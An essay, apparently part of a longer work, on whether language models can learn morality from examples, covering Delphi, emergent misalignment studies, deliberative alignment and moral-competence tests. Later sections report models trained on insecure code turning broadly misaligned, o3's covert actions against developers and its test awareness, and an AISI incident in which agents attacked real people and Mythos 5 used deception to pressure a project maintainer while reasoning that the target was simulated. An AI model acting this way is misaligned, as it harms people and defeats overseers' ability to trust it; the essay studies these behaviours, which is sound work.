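Churchland thought that children become morally skilled mainly through examples, practice and correction, and that stated rules play a smaller part. If that is enough for a child, a network that saw enough good examples might become morally skilled too. One team has tested this by training a language model on more than a million moral verdicts. Others have found that training a model on a few thousand examples of bad code can make it behave badly in situations unrelated to code.

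### How people learn and unlearn

On Churchland's account, a child forms a moral prototype by meeting or practising many instances of it, and each failure changes her connections slightly. The simplest skills have to come first because later skills use them. For example, a boy who cannot see that his friend is embarrassed cannot learn when to change the subject. In *Rules*, Churchland says that an infant under one can tell happiness from sadness but little else. A schoolchild can recognize most of the subtler emotions, though probably only in children like herself, and a normal adult can recognize them in almost anyone.

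A skewed upbringing produces distorted prototypes, which are hard to replace. A badly taught young adult has to unlearn as well as learn, at an age when people adapt and imitate less readily than children do. He is also unlikely to find a community as patient as the one most children grow up in. Prison makes this worse by surrounding him with people whose training was similar. Churchland therefore suggests spending more on the early surroundings of disadvantaged children. He also speculates that drugs might one day restore young offenders' childlike capacity to learn, but he thinks they would be wasted without good social training, because only long experience can adjust so many neural connections.

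He identifies a person's character with the configuration of her connection strengths, which is why he thought no sudden conversion could reform it.

Particularists also need to explain how people learn without rules. Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, observes that Dancy credits good judgement to a successful moral education but hardly describes one. The generalist Brad Hooker doubts that particularists can do better. Jackson finds an answer in Dewey, who thought that shared activity forms habits, which make certain features of a situation stand out. At Jackson's church, for example, children raise money to buy livestock for families in need. They work out what would help, choose the animals and run the fundraising with adults, and so come to notice need elsewhere. Jackson adds that other people accept or dispute a child's description of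 a situation. This makes the account more believable, but much of that correction comes in words, so the child is not learning from examples alone.

Research suggests that children sometimes need very few examples, and that giving them reasons may help. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once often objected when a puppet did it differently, though nobody had said there was a right way. In 1967 Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children whose parents explained how misbehaviour hurt others tended to be more morally mature than those whose parents relied on force and threats. But considerate children may be easier to reason with, so the link does not prove that the explanations made the children more mature.

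### Delphi

The most direct attempt to teach a network morals by example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and put online for the public to question. They began with a language model of 11 billion weights that had been given extra training in everyday common sense. Judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for instance, takes common sense. They then trained the model on 1.7 million verdicts about briefly described situations, mostly from educated white Americans. Given a new situation, Delphi produces a short verdict such as "it's rude", without reasons.

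*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi's verdicts matched people's on 92.8 percent of new examples. The verdicts of GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, matched people's on 79.5 percent without special training. Delphi could also take account of details. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. The team wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, though the size of the shift often differed.

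After training on fewer than 2,000 verdicts, a thousandth of its examples, Delphi already agreed with people 86.9 percent of the time. Training on the full set roughly halved its errors. The smaller set could hardly have taught it what funerals, libraries and lawnmowers are, or why people mind noise at night. Most of that knowledge must have come from its earlier training on text. Like a child who can already talk, Delphi was therefore not learning morals from examples alone.

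The team also trained one version only on simple situations, such as speaking, and another on a mixture that included detailed ones, such as speaking loudly in a library. The second version scored higher, 89.7 percent against 87.1, with only a seventh as many examples. This suggests that simple cases alone are poor preparation for complicated ones, but the team did not vary the order of the examples, so the test does not show whether simple skills must come first. Guarini's network likewise learned best from verdicts on both partial and complete cases.

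Some of Delphi's mistakes were ones that people rarely make. It misjudged "performing genocide if it creates jobs". According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it also did poorly on unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents okay and spending $15 billion wasteful. A disclaimer was added to the website within days of Delphi's release.

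The genocide error seems to result from skewed training. People seldom ask whether genocide is worth it, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts included few such trade-offs. Delphi was presumably trained on many ordinary acts that a good purpose made acceptable, and extended the pattern too far. A child has no more examples of genocide to learn from than Delphi had, but she can work out that no number of jobs would make up for so many deaths.

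To measure Delphi's social biases, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the sentences overall, but about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2 percent. Delphi may have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, in which poor people often lack what they have a right to. The team then collected verdicts on questions that Delphi had answered badly in public, added them to the training data and retrained it. The error rate on the original sentences fell to 0.7 percent, so these well-chosen examples removed about half of the errors.

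### The objection to averaging

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project. They argue that a network trained like this can at best reproduce the judgements of the people it learned from. An average of those judgements is no substitute for ethics, they say, because it leaves out the argument and dissent through which moral views develop. They also point out that Delphi's training mixed different kinds of judgement. For example, it classed drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, although this is unwise rather than immoral.

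Talat and colleagues say that the team settled what counted as correct by a majority vote of three workers. A vote like that does more than reflect common opinion. If one person in ten disagrees with a common view, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen workers disagree with it is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A view that 10 percent of people hold would thus decide fewer than 3 percent of the labels. If the dissenters are right, as early opponents of slavery were, the network is even less likely to learn their view from these labels than from a random person's verdict.

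Jiang and colleagues answer that they set out to predict people's judgements, not to establish moral truth. Talat and colleagues reply that labelling an act wrong is prescriptive, whatever the machine's makers intended. They have a point, since someone who asks Delphi whether to report a colleague probably wants advice rather than a prediction of what other people would say.

The team also agrees that examples are not enough. They follow Rawls, who held that ethics must work "from both ends", using principles to correct common judgements as well as the reverse. One of their later systems breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds ten moral rules such as a ban on killing, and looks for the overall verdict that causes the fewest contradictions. In the genocide question, a rule then counts against genocide even if it would create jobs.

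### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Delphi mostly learned what its trainers meant it to learn. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a model that learned far more than its examples contained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short course of further training, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 chosen in advance. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way.

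Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that reproduced it with other models and other training data, including bad medical advice.

If moral knowledge were a list of rules, it would be surprising that training a model on insecure code also led it to praise Nazis, since removing one rule would leave the others untouched. It is less surprising on Churchland's account, because the same connections serve many situations and a change made for one can affect the rest. But shared connections alone would equally explain a model that became confused about everything instead of wicked, so the model must have connected bad code with other kinds of bad conduct. This fits the idea of character as a single structure better than Churchland's other description of it, as a profile of skills that can fail separately, as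 Boswell's did.

The speed of the change is harder for Churchland to explain. He held that character takes decades to form, but 6,000 examples are a tiny addition to the text a language model has already learned from. His view could still be right if the short training selected a character the model had already learned slowly from text, rather than creating a new one.

### Evidence that the model already had the pattern

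Nadaf looked for such a pattern in a model with 14 billion weights before giving it any bad training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code.

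Nadaf then gave the model bad training while removing these directions from its activity. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any bad training, caused up to 45.4 percent of its answers to be misaligned.

This is good evidence that the bad training used something already in the model. However, removing the directions stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour as well as from generalising it. Nadaf also started with a model already trained as an assistant, and so could not tell when the pattern had formed.

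*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such patterns come from. In four models, bad training strengthened internal features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time in well-behaved models, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activity on a test question before the bad training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

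A simple calculation shows how selection could be quick. Suppose a model's predictions amount to a bet about what kind of character is speaking, with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it is a malicious one. Suppose also that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a careful one to hand over unsafe code without a warning. After three such examples the odds are even:

(1 / 1,000) × 10³ = 1.

After six examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. Real training changes the weights in small steps and needs many more examples, but it can still be much faster than learning what malice is like from scratch. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises earlier work that supports this picture. In that work, becoming generally bad fitted the training examples better, and more stably, than becoming bad on one task only.

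The question is still open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have supported rival explanations with different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. So if training selects a character, it does not always select the same one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier reports implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost instantly, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

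Selection seems the better explanation of the speed. If so, moral learning may still be slow even though emergent misalignment shows that conduct can change quickly, because a network can have learned several patterns of conduct and switch between them after little training. The same may be true of Churchland's sudden convert. A repentant swindler has spent decades learning to notice what people want and fear, and might put that skill to honest use within a week.

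### How well a bad lesson can be undone

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give some support to Churchland's claim that unlearning is hard. They trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poison and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had limited the bad pattern to contexts that resembled the poisonous recipes, without removing it.

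They also tried to repair models that had learned from insecure code by training them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it had to format its answers like code, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 percent. Repairing the model looks easier than reforming an adult, though the model had been well behaved before its bad training and had an earlier pattern to return to.

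These results also weaken the idea that character is a single structure. A model that is pleasant until someone mentions the sea, and then becomes dangerous, has something more like several characters, each with its own cues. People's behavior also varies with their surroundings, but few people become dangerous on hearing an ordinary word.

### Whether a reason changes the lesson

In the experiments on insecure code, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same faulty code, but in examples where the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so what a model learned from the code depended on why the user had asked for it. In the calculation above, a careful character and a malicious one would both supply faulty code to a teacher who asked for it, so the odds between them would not change.

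Dubiński and colleagues found that the reason protected the model less than it had seemed to. The table shows the share of misaligned answers GPT-4.1 gave after different kinds of training.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, mixed with four times as many good answers | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that a user requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
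| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The first and second rows used different cues, so the gap between 31.2 and 7.1 percent is only a rough measure of the reason's effect. In Nadaf's smaller model, the reason did not help. Versions trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Yet at the first step of training, the unexplained code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers. The reason seems to have affected the training, but not enough to improve this model's answers.

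Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, paired with an instruction to give obviously wrong answers. When a different model had written the false answers, repeating the instruction later made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself. In a related test with other models, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

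The reasons in these experiments explain why someone asked for a bad answer, not why an act is right or wrong, so they cannot show that moral explanations teach better than moral examples. They do show that the same example can teach different things depending on the explanation given with it. A child who sees her father push a stranger may learn that pushing is allowed, unless someone tells her that a car was coming.

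### Written rules and written reasons

AI companies do not rely on examples alone. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, published in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules. The model first answers questions with the relevant rules in its prompt, reasoning in writing about how they apply. A second model, also given the rules, selects the good answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the selected answers and their reasoning, so that it has to learn the rules. Further training rewards answers that the second model rates as following the rules.

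In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research used this method to train the model o3 not to act covertly against the wishes of its users or developers. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The trained model also identified tests as tests more often, which may account for some of the improvement.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but otherwise says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It also tries to explain its reasons. One of its arguments against rigid rules resembles the findings on insecure code. If a company trains a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person, the model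 might learn to behave more broadly like someone who cares more about protecting himself than about the person he is talking to.

Churchland would probably welcome the preference for judgement, but not the idea that a long document could produce it. Neither company, though, expects a model to become good just by reading. OpenAI's model practises applying the rules to many cases, and Anthropic uses its constitution to generate conversations and to rank possible answers for training. In both methods, the text guides the choice of examples, and training on them turns the text into a skill. This closely resembles the partnership Clark described between moral language and trained recognition.

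Both methods combine text with examples, so their success cannot show how much the text and the examples each contribute. A fairer test would train copies of one model on the same moral cases, giving some copies only the verdicts, others the verdicts with a rule, and others the verdicts with reasons. The most revealing test cases, such as a father who pushes a stranger when no car is coming, would look like the training cases but call for a different verdict.

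## Whether language models judge and act consistently

An ability has to be fairly consistent to count as a skill, since someone who returns a single tennis serve may have been lucky. If moral knowledge is a skill, a language model that has it should reach sound verdicts however a question is phrased, and act on them when it has a task to finish. Most tests check neither of these things. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most measured how well a model's verdicts match people's, as the Delphi team did.

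### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose a different approach in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

A language model may give a right answer by imitation, because it has learned from most of what people have put online, including the puzzles that philosophers and psychologists use and long discussions of the answers. A model that approves of diverting the runaway train may have weighed five lives against one, or it may be repeating what people usually write about that case. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may copy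 the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

One remedy is to write cases that no model has seen, designed to keep models from guessing the expected answer. UAB Reporter mentions an example in which artificial insemination leaves a family with very tangled relationships. A model that has only learned which words tend to go with incest might condemn the case because of those associations alone.

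Haas and colleagues would also change the details of each case, as one could with Ruth's broken promise. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They would also ask the same question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg describe similar inconsistency in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail.

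A harder problem is that moral norms differ between cultures, so a question may have several good answers. Better test design can't remove this difficulty, and the group suggests an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. Current models seem to handle disagreement poorly. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models matched people's judgements of real dilemmas when most people agreed, but failed to reflect the range of views when people were divided, relying on a narrower set of values.

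Competence in this sense does not require feeling. Freire and colleagues distinguish it from a stronger kind that includes motivation and concern for others. A model could therefore judge consistently even if its stated reasons had no effect on its verdicts. It could also judge for good reasons without being motivated to act on its judgements. Consistency, the effect of stated reasons on verdicts, and motivation each need a separate test.

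Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, but this assumes that the grader already has the competence being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features of a story after changes that should not matter morally. This can reveal inconsistent judgement, but passing does not show that a model judges well, because a model that always missed the same feature would also pass.

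### Advice that readers admire

May thinks people have been too quick to credit language models with moral expertise. One source of the idea that models have this expertise is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, in which Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. They also rated a GPT model's moral explanations above those of ordinary Americans.

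An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), had a similar result. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. Participants rated the model's evaluations higher, especially when the act directly harmed someone. But when asked to guess the source, they could tell the two apart, so GPT-4's answers evidently had a recognisable style. If participants liked that style, it could account for some of the high ratings.

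*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to control for style. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a sample. People with experience of ethical decisions then compared how useful GPT-4's advice and Appiah's were. This is a fairer comparison, but a model that can pick up a philosopher's manner from one sample is also good at the kind of imitation that Haas and colleagues worry about.

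Ratings like these are evidence that the models are skilled at giving advice. That advice may help someone with a dilemma regardless of how the models produced it. But the ratings do not show whether the considerations in the advice led to its conclusion, and the models never had to act on what they recommended.

### Naming the considerations

Zhu and Lazar applied a stricter standard than readers' approval by comparing models' lists of relevant points with philosophers' lists. They found that the leading models covered most of the philosophers' points. They then examined what each side had left out in the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have made the most points that models missed, using lists from 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even in these dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made.

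Most of the models' extra points were about how to discuss a dilemma well, such as by suggesting practical steps or admitting uncertainty. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The two sides were nearly level on consequences, duties and roles together, where the models had 1,448 points of their own and the philosophers had 1,330.

Zhu and Lazar also challenge the low scores that models had received on the original test, MoReBench. They paired criteria written by philosophers with criteria written by models that made much the same point. The models' discussions met the philosophers' criteria 81.4 percent of the time and the model-written criteria 89.4 percent of the time. The philosophers' criteria often required two things at once, or a particular phrasing. This helps explain why rewriting the over-specific criteria raised the models' scores so much.

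Part of that rise is built in, because a more general criterion is easier to meet, and the two models that did the rewriting, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among those tested. The new marks also separate models poorly. Gemma 3 4B, with about 4 billion weights, scored 89.0, while the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original low marks were weak evidence of bad moral reasoning, but their case that the reasoning is good is weaker. As they point out, no philosophers took the discussion test, so nobody knows how humans would score.

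They limit their conclusion to tidy written dilemmas, and cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues also found that several models struggled with irrelevant details, though under favourable conditions the models reasoned at least as well as people. A model can evidently be good at naming moral considerations when asked but worse at noticing them in a cluttered story, and Churchland thought that noticing them was most of the skill.

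### Choices and stated reasons

A person can give a reason for a choice without having chosen for that reason. Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and colleagues compared the reasons that 13 language models gave with the options they chose in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Each faced six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying wife and whether to break a promise. The researchers either asked for an answer directly, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model then sorted the more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

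| Kind of reasoning | Models' answers | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–3: punishment, self-interest, others' approval | 4% | 30% |
| Stage 4: keeping to rules and laws | 10% | 50% |
| Stages 5–6: rights and general principles | 86% | 20% |

The human figures are approximate values from earlier research in which people answered different questions. Model size made little difference. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, mostly appealed to rights and principles. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training has taught models how mature moral reasoning sounds, without the development that underlies it in people.

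The table is weak evidence for that. Developers reward models for answers that mention rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's highest stages consist of the same appeals, so we should expect high scores whether or not a model grasps the reasons. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They also argue that a model that reasons at the same stage about every dilemma is not responding to the dilemmas at all. But their own results count against this, because the models' choices clearly depended on the story. The models nearly always broke the rule in the promise and stolen-food cases, and nearly always kept it in a case about whether a doctor should tell the truth.

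More direct evidence comes from the mismatch between high-stage reasons and what the researchers classed as lower-stage choices. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, which both had extra training in reasoning.

However, a choice probably doesn't have a stage. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons because someone at any stage could choose either option. A husband might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, or because he thinks the chemist has rights too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* treats breaking the rule as the principled option, so a model that kept a rule on principle could look inconsistent. A more informative test would remove the stated reason, either from the story or by weakening the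 matching direction inside the model, and check whether the choice changes.

### Putting seven wrongs in order

If a model is really weighing one wrong against another, its choices must be consistent, whatever reasons it gives. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one requirement of consistency, transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* A judge that thinks A is worse than B and B is worse than C should also think A is worse than C.

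Their example is a military planner with three possible targets of equal military value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, which offends against care for people's feelings. Attacking B would destroy an ally's tank, which offends against loyalty. Attacking C would destroy a religious site, which offends against sanctity. Suppose that a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If numbers stood for how wrong each attack is, they would have to satisfy

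A > B > C > A,

which is impossible, because A would have to be greater than itself. Whichever target the model chose, there would be another that it judged less bad. Yet it could offer a respectable reason for each comparison taken alone.

Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs in seven categories from Moral Foundations Theory, counting physical and emotional care separately. They used six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least serious, and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices. The model had to reply with only "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each reply.

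A model passes the loosest of their three tests if one ranking predicts its more probable reply in all 21 pairs. A stricter test also requires the model to give that reply a probability of at least 90 percent every time. The remaining test lets a model switch between several rankings, as might suit questions on which reasonable people disagree, but it still rules out some patterns. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, then A is worse than C in every ranking it uses, so it cannot be undecided between A and C.

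| Models | One ranking | One ranking, at least 90% sure | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 together | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices have only partial and unstable structure. The stricter tests bear this out, but 36 passes out of 60 on the loosest test is far from random. There are 2²¹ ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 7! of them fit a ranking. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would pass with a probability of

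7! / 2²¹ = 5,040 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.24 percent.

The choices were systematic, but they need not have been based on moral considerations. For instance, if the categories came in a fixed order, a model that always picked the description listed first would also pass.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions, the model's ranking or its breaches of transitivity changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be slight, since two neighbouring wrongs trading places counts as a change. Others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first among the seven wrongs, but sixth when the same descriptions appeared in the opposite order. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with no change in three of its six comparisons.

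Averaging the models' answers hid these inconsistencies. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models passed both the loosest test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. Yet Gemini had not passed the mixture test in any of its 12 separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets.

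Averaging over the two orders cancels a bias towards one position, so the averages may still reflect a real tendency. But human raters had judged the physical harms more serious than the disloyal acts in every set, so the models may have been responding to how bad these particular acts were rather than to the relative importance of care and loyalty.

People did better on transitivity in the earlier study, but the comparison is inexact because researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices and must allow for chance. The order of cases also affects human moral judgements, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether it affects models more than people.

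The researchers queried the models between January and April 2026, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide the necessary probabilities, and switch off any reasoning before the reply. The results therefore concern quick judgement, the skill that most interested Churchland. Models that can reason first might give more orderly answers.

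### What a model says and what it does

A model gives up nothing by answering a written dilemma well, so such dilemmas are a poor test of motivation. A task in which wrongdoing would help is a better test, and one arose by accident in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer systems, and had given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to attack a real software project and used deception to pressure the person who ran it.

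AISI examined the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model often agreed that it would be harmful when asked, but went ahead with the attack when left to continue. Attacks were no less frequent when the summary was changed to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

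This looks like a failure of motivation, much as EVR could describe a sensible course of action without following it. But in its written reasoning, the model often concluded, wrongly, that the target was part of the simulation. If the model relied on that conclusion, it made a factual mistake rather than acting against its own moral judgement, since an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. However, it never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model carry on with its task.

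People reason like this too. Someone who wants to keep a wallet she has found may persuade herself that its owner is rich and won't miss the money. She still knows that stealing is wrong, but she has described the case to herself so that it doesn't fit her prototype of theft. AISI did not test people in a comparable situation, so its results cannot show whether models do this more than people do. The bystander studies are not a close comparison either, because ignoring someone in need is easier than attacking a stranger.

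The question about harm may itself have made a difference by drawing the model's attention to the victim, whereas the task drew it to the goal. If so, the model had the relevant knowledge throughout but used it only when something prompted it to.

The problem is much worse in some models than in others. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. But AISI saw similar conduct from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations. After some earlier incidents, Anthropic had already found Mythos 5 unusually prone to biased reasoning and recklessness. It could not identify a single cause in the model's training, but found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models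 over time.

Unlike most models in the studies of written dilemmas, these are among the most capable of 2026, so their failures are not due to being outdated. But the evidence comes only from cybersecurity tests, and models may behave differently when they classify a situation as a test.

AISI also warns that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions. The claim that the target was simulated may have led to the attack, or it may have been an excuse for an attack the model was going to make anyway. Researchers with access to the model's activation patterns could try to test which by strengthening whatever represents the target as real. If the attacks then stopped, the false belief was probably causing them. If they continued, the model would be attacking someone it represented as real, which would be much clearer evidence that its moral judgement was not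 guiding its actions.
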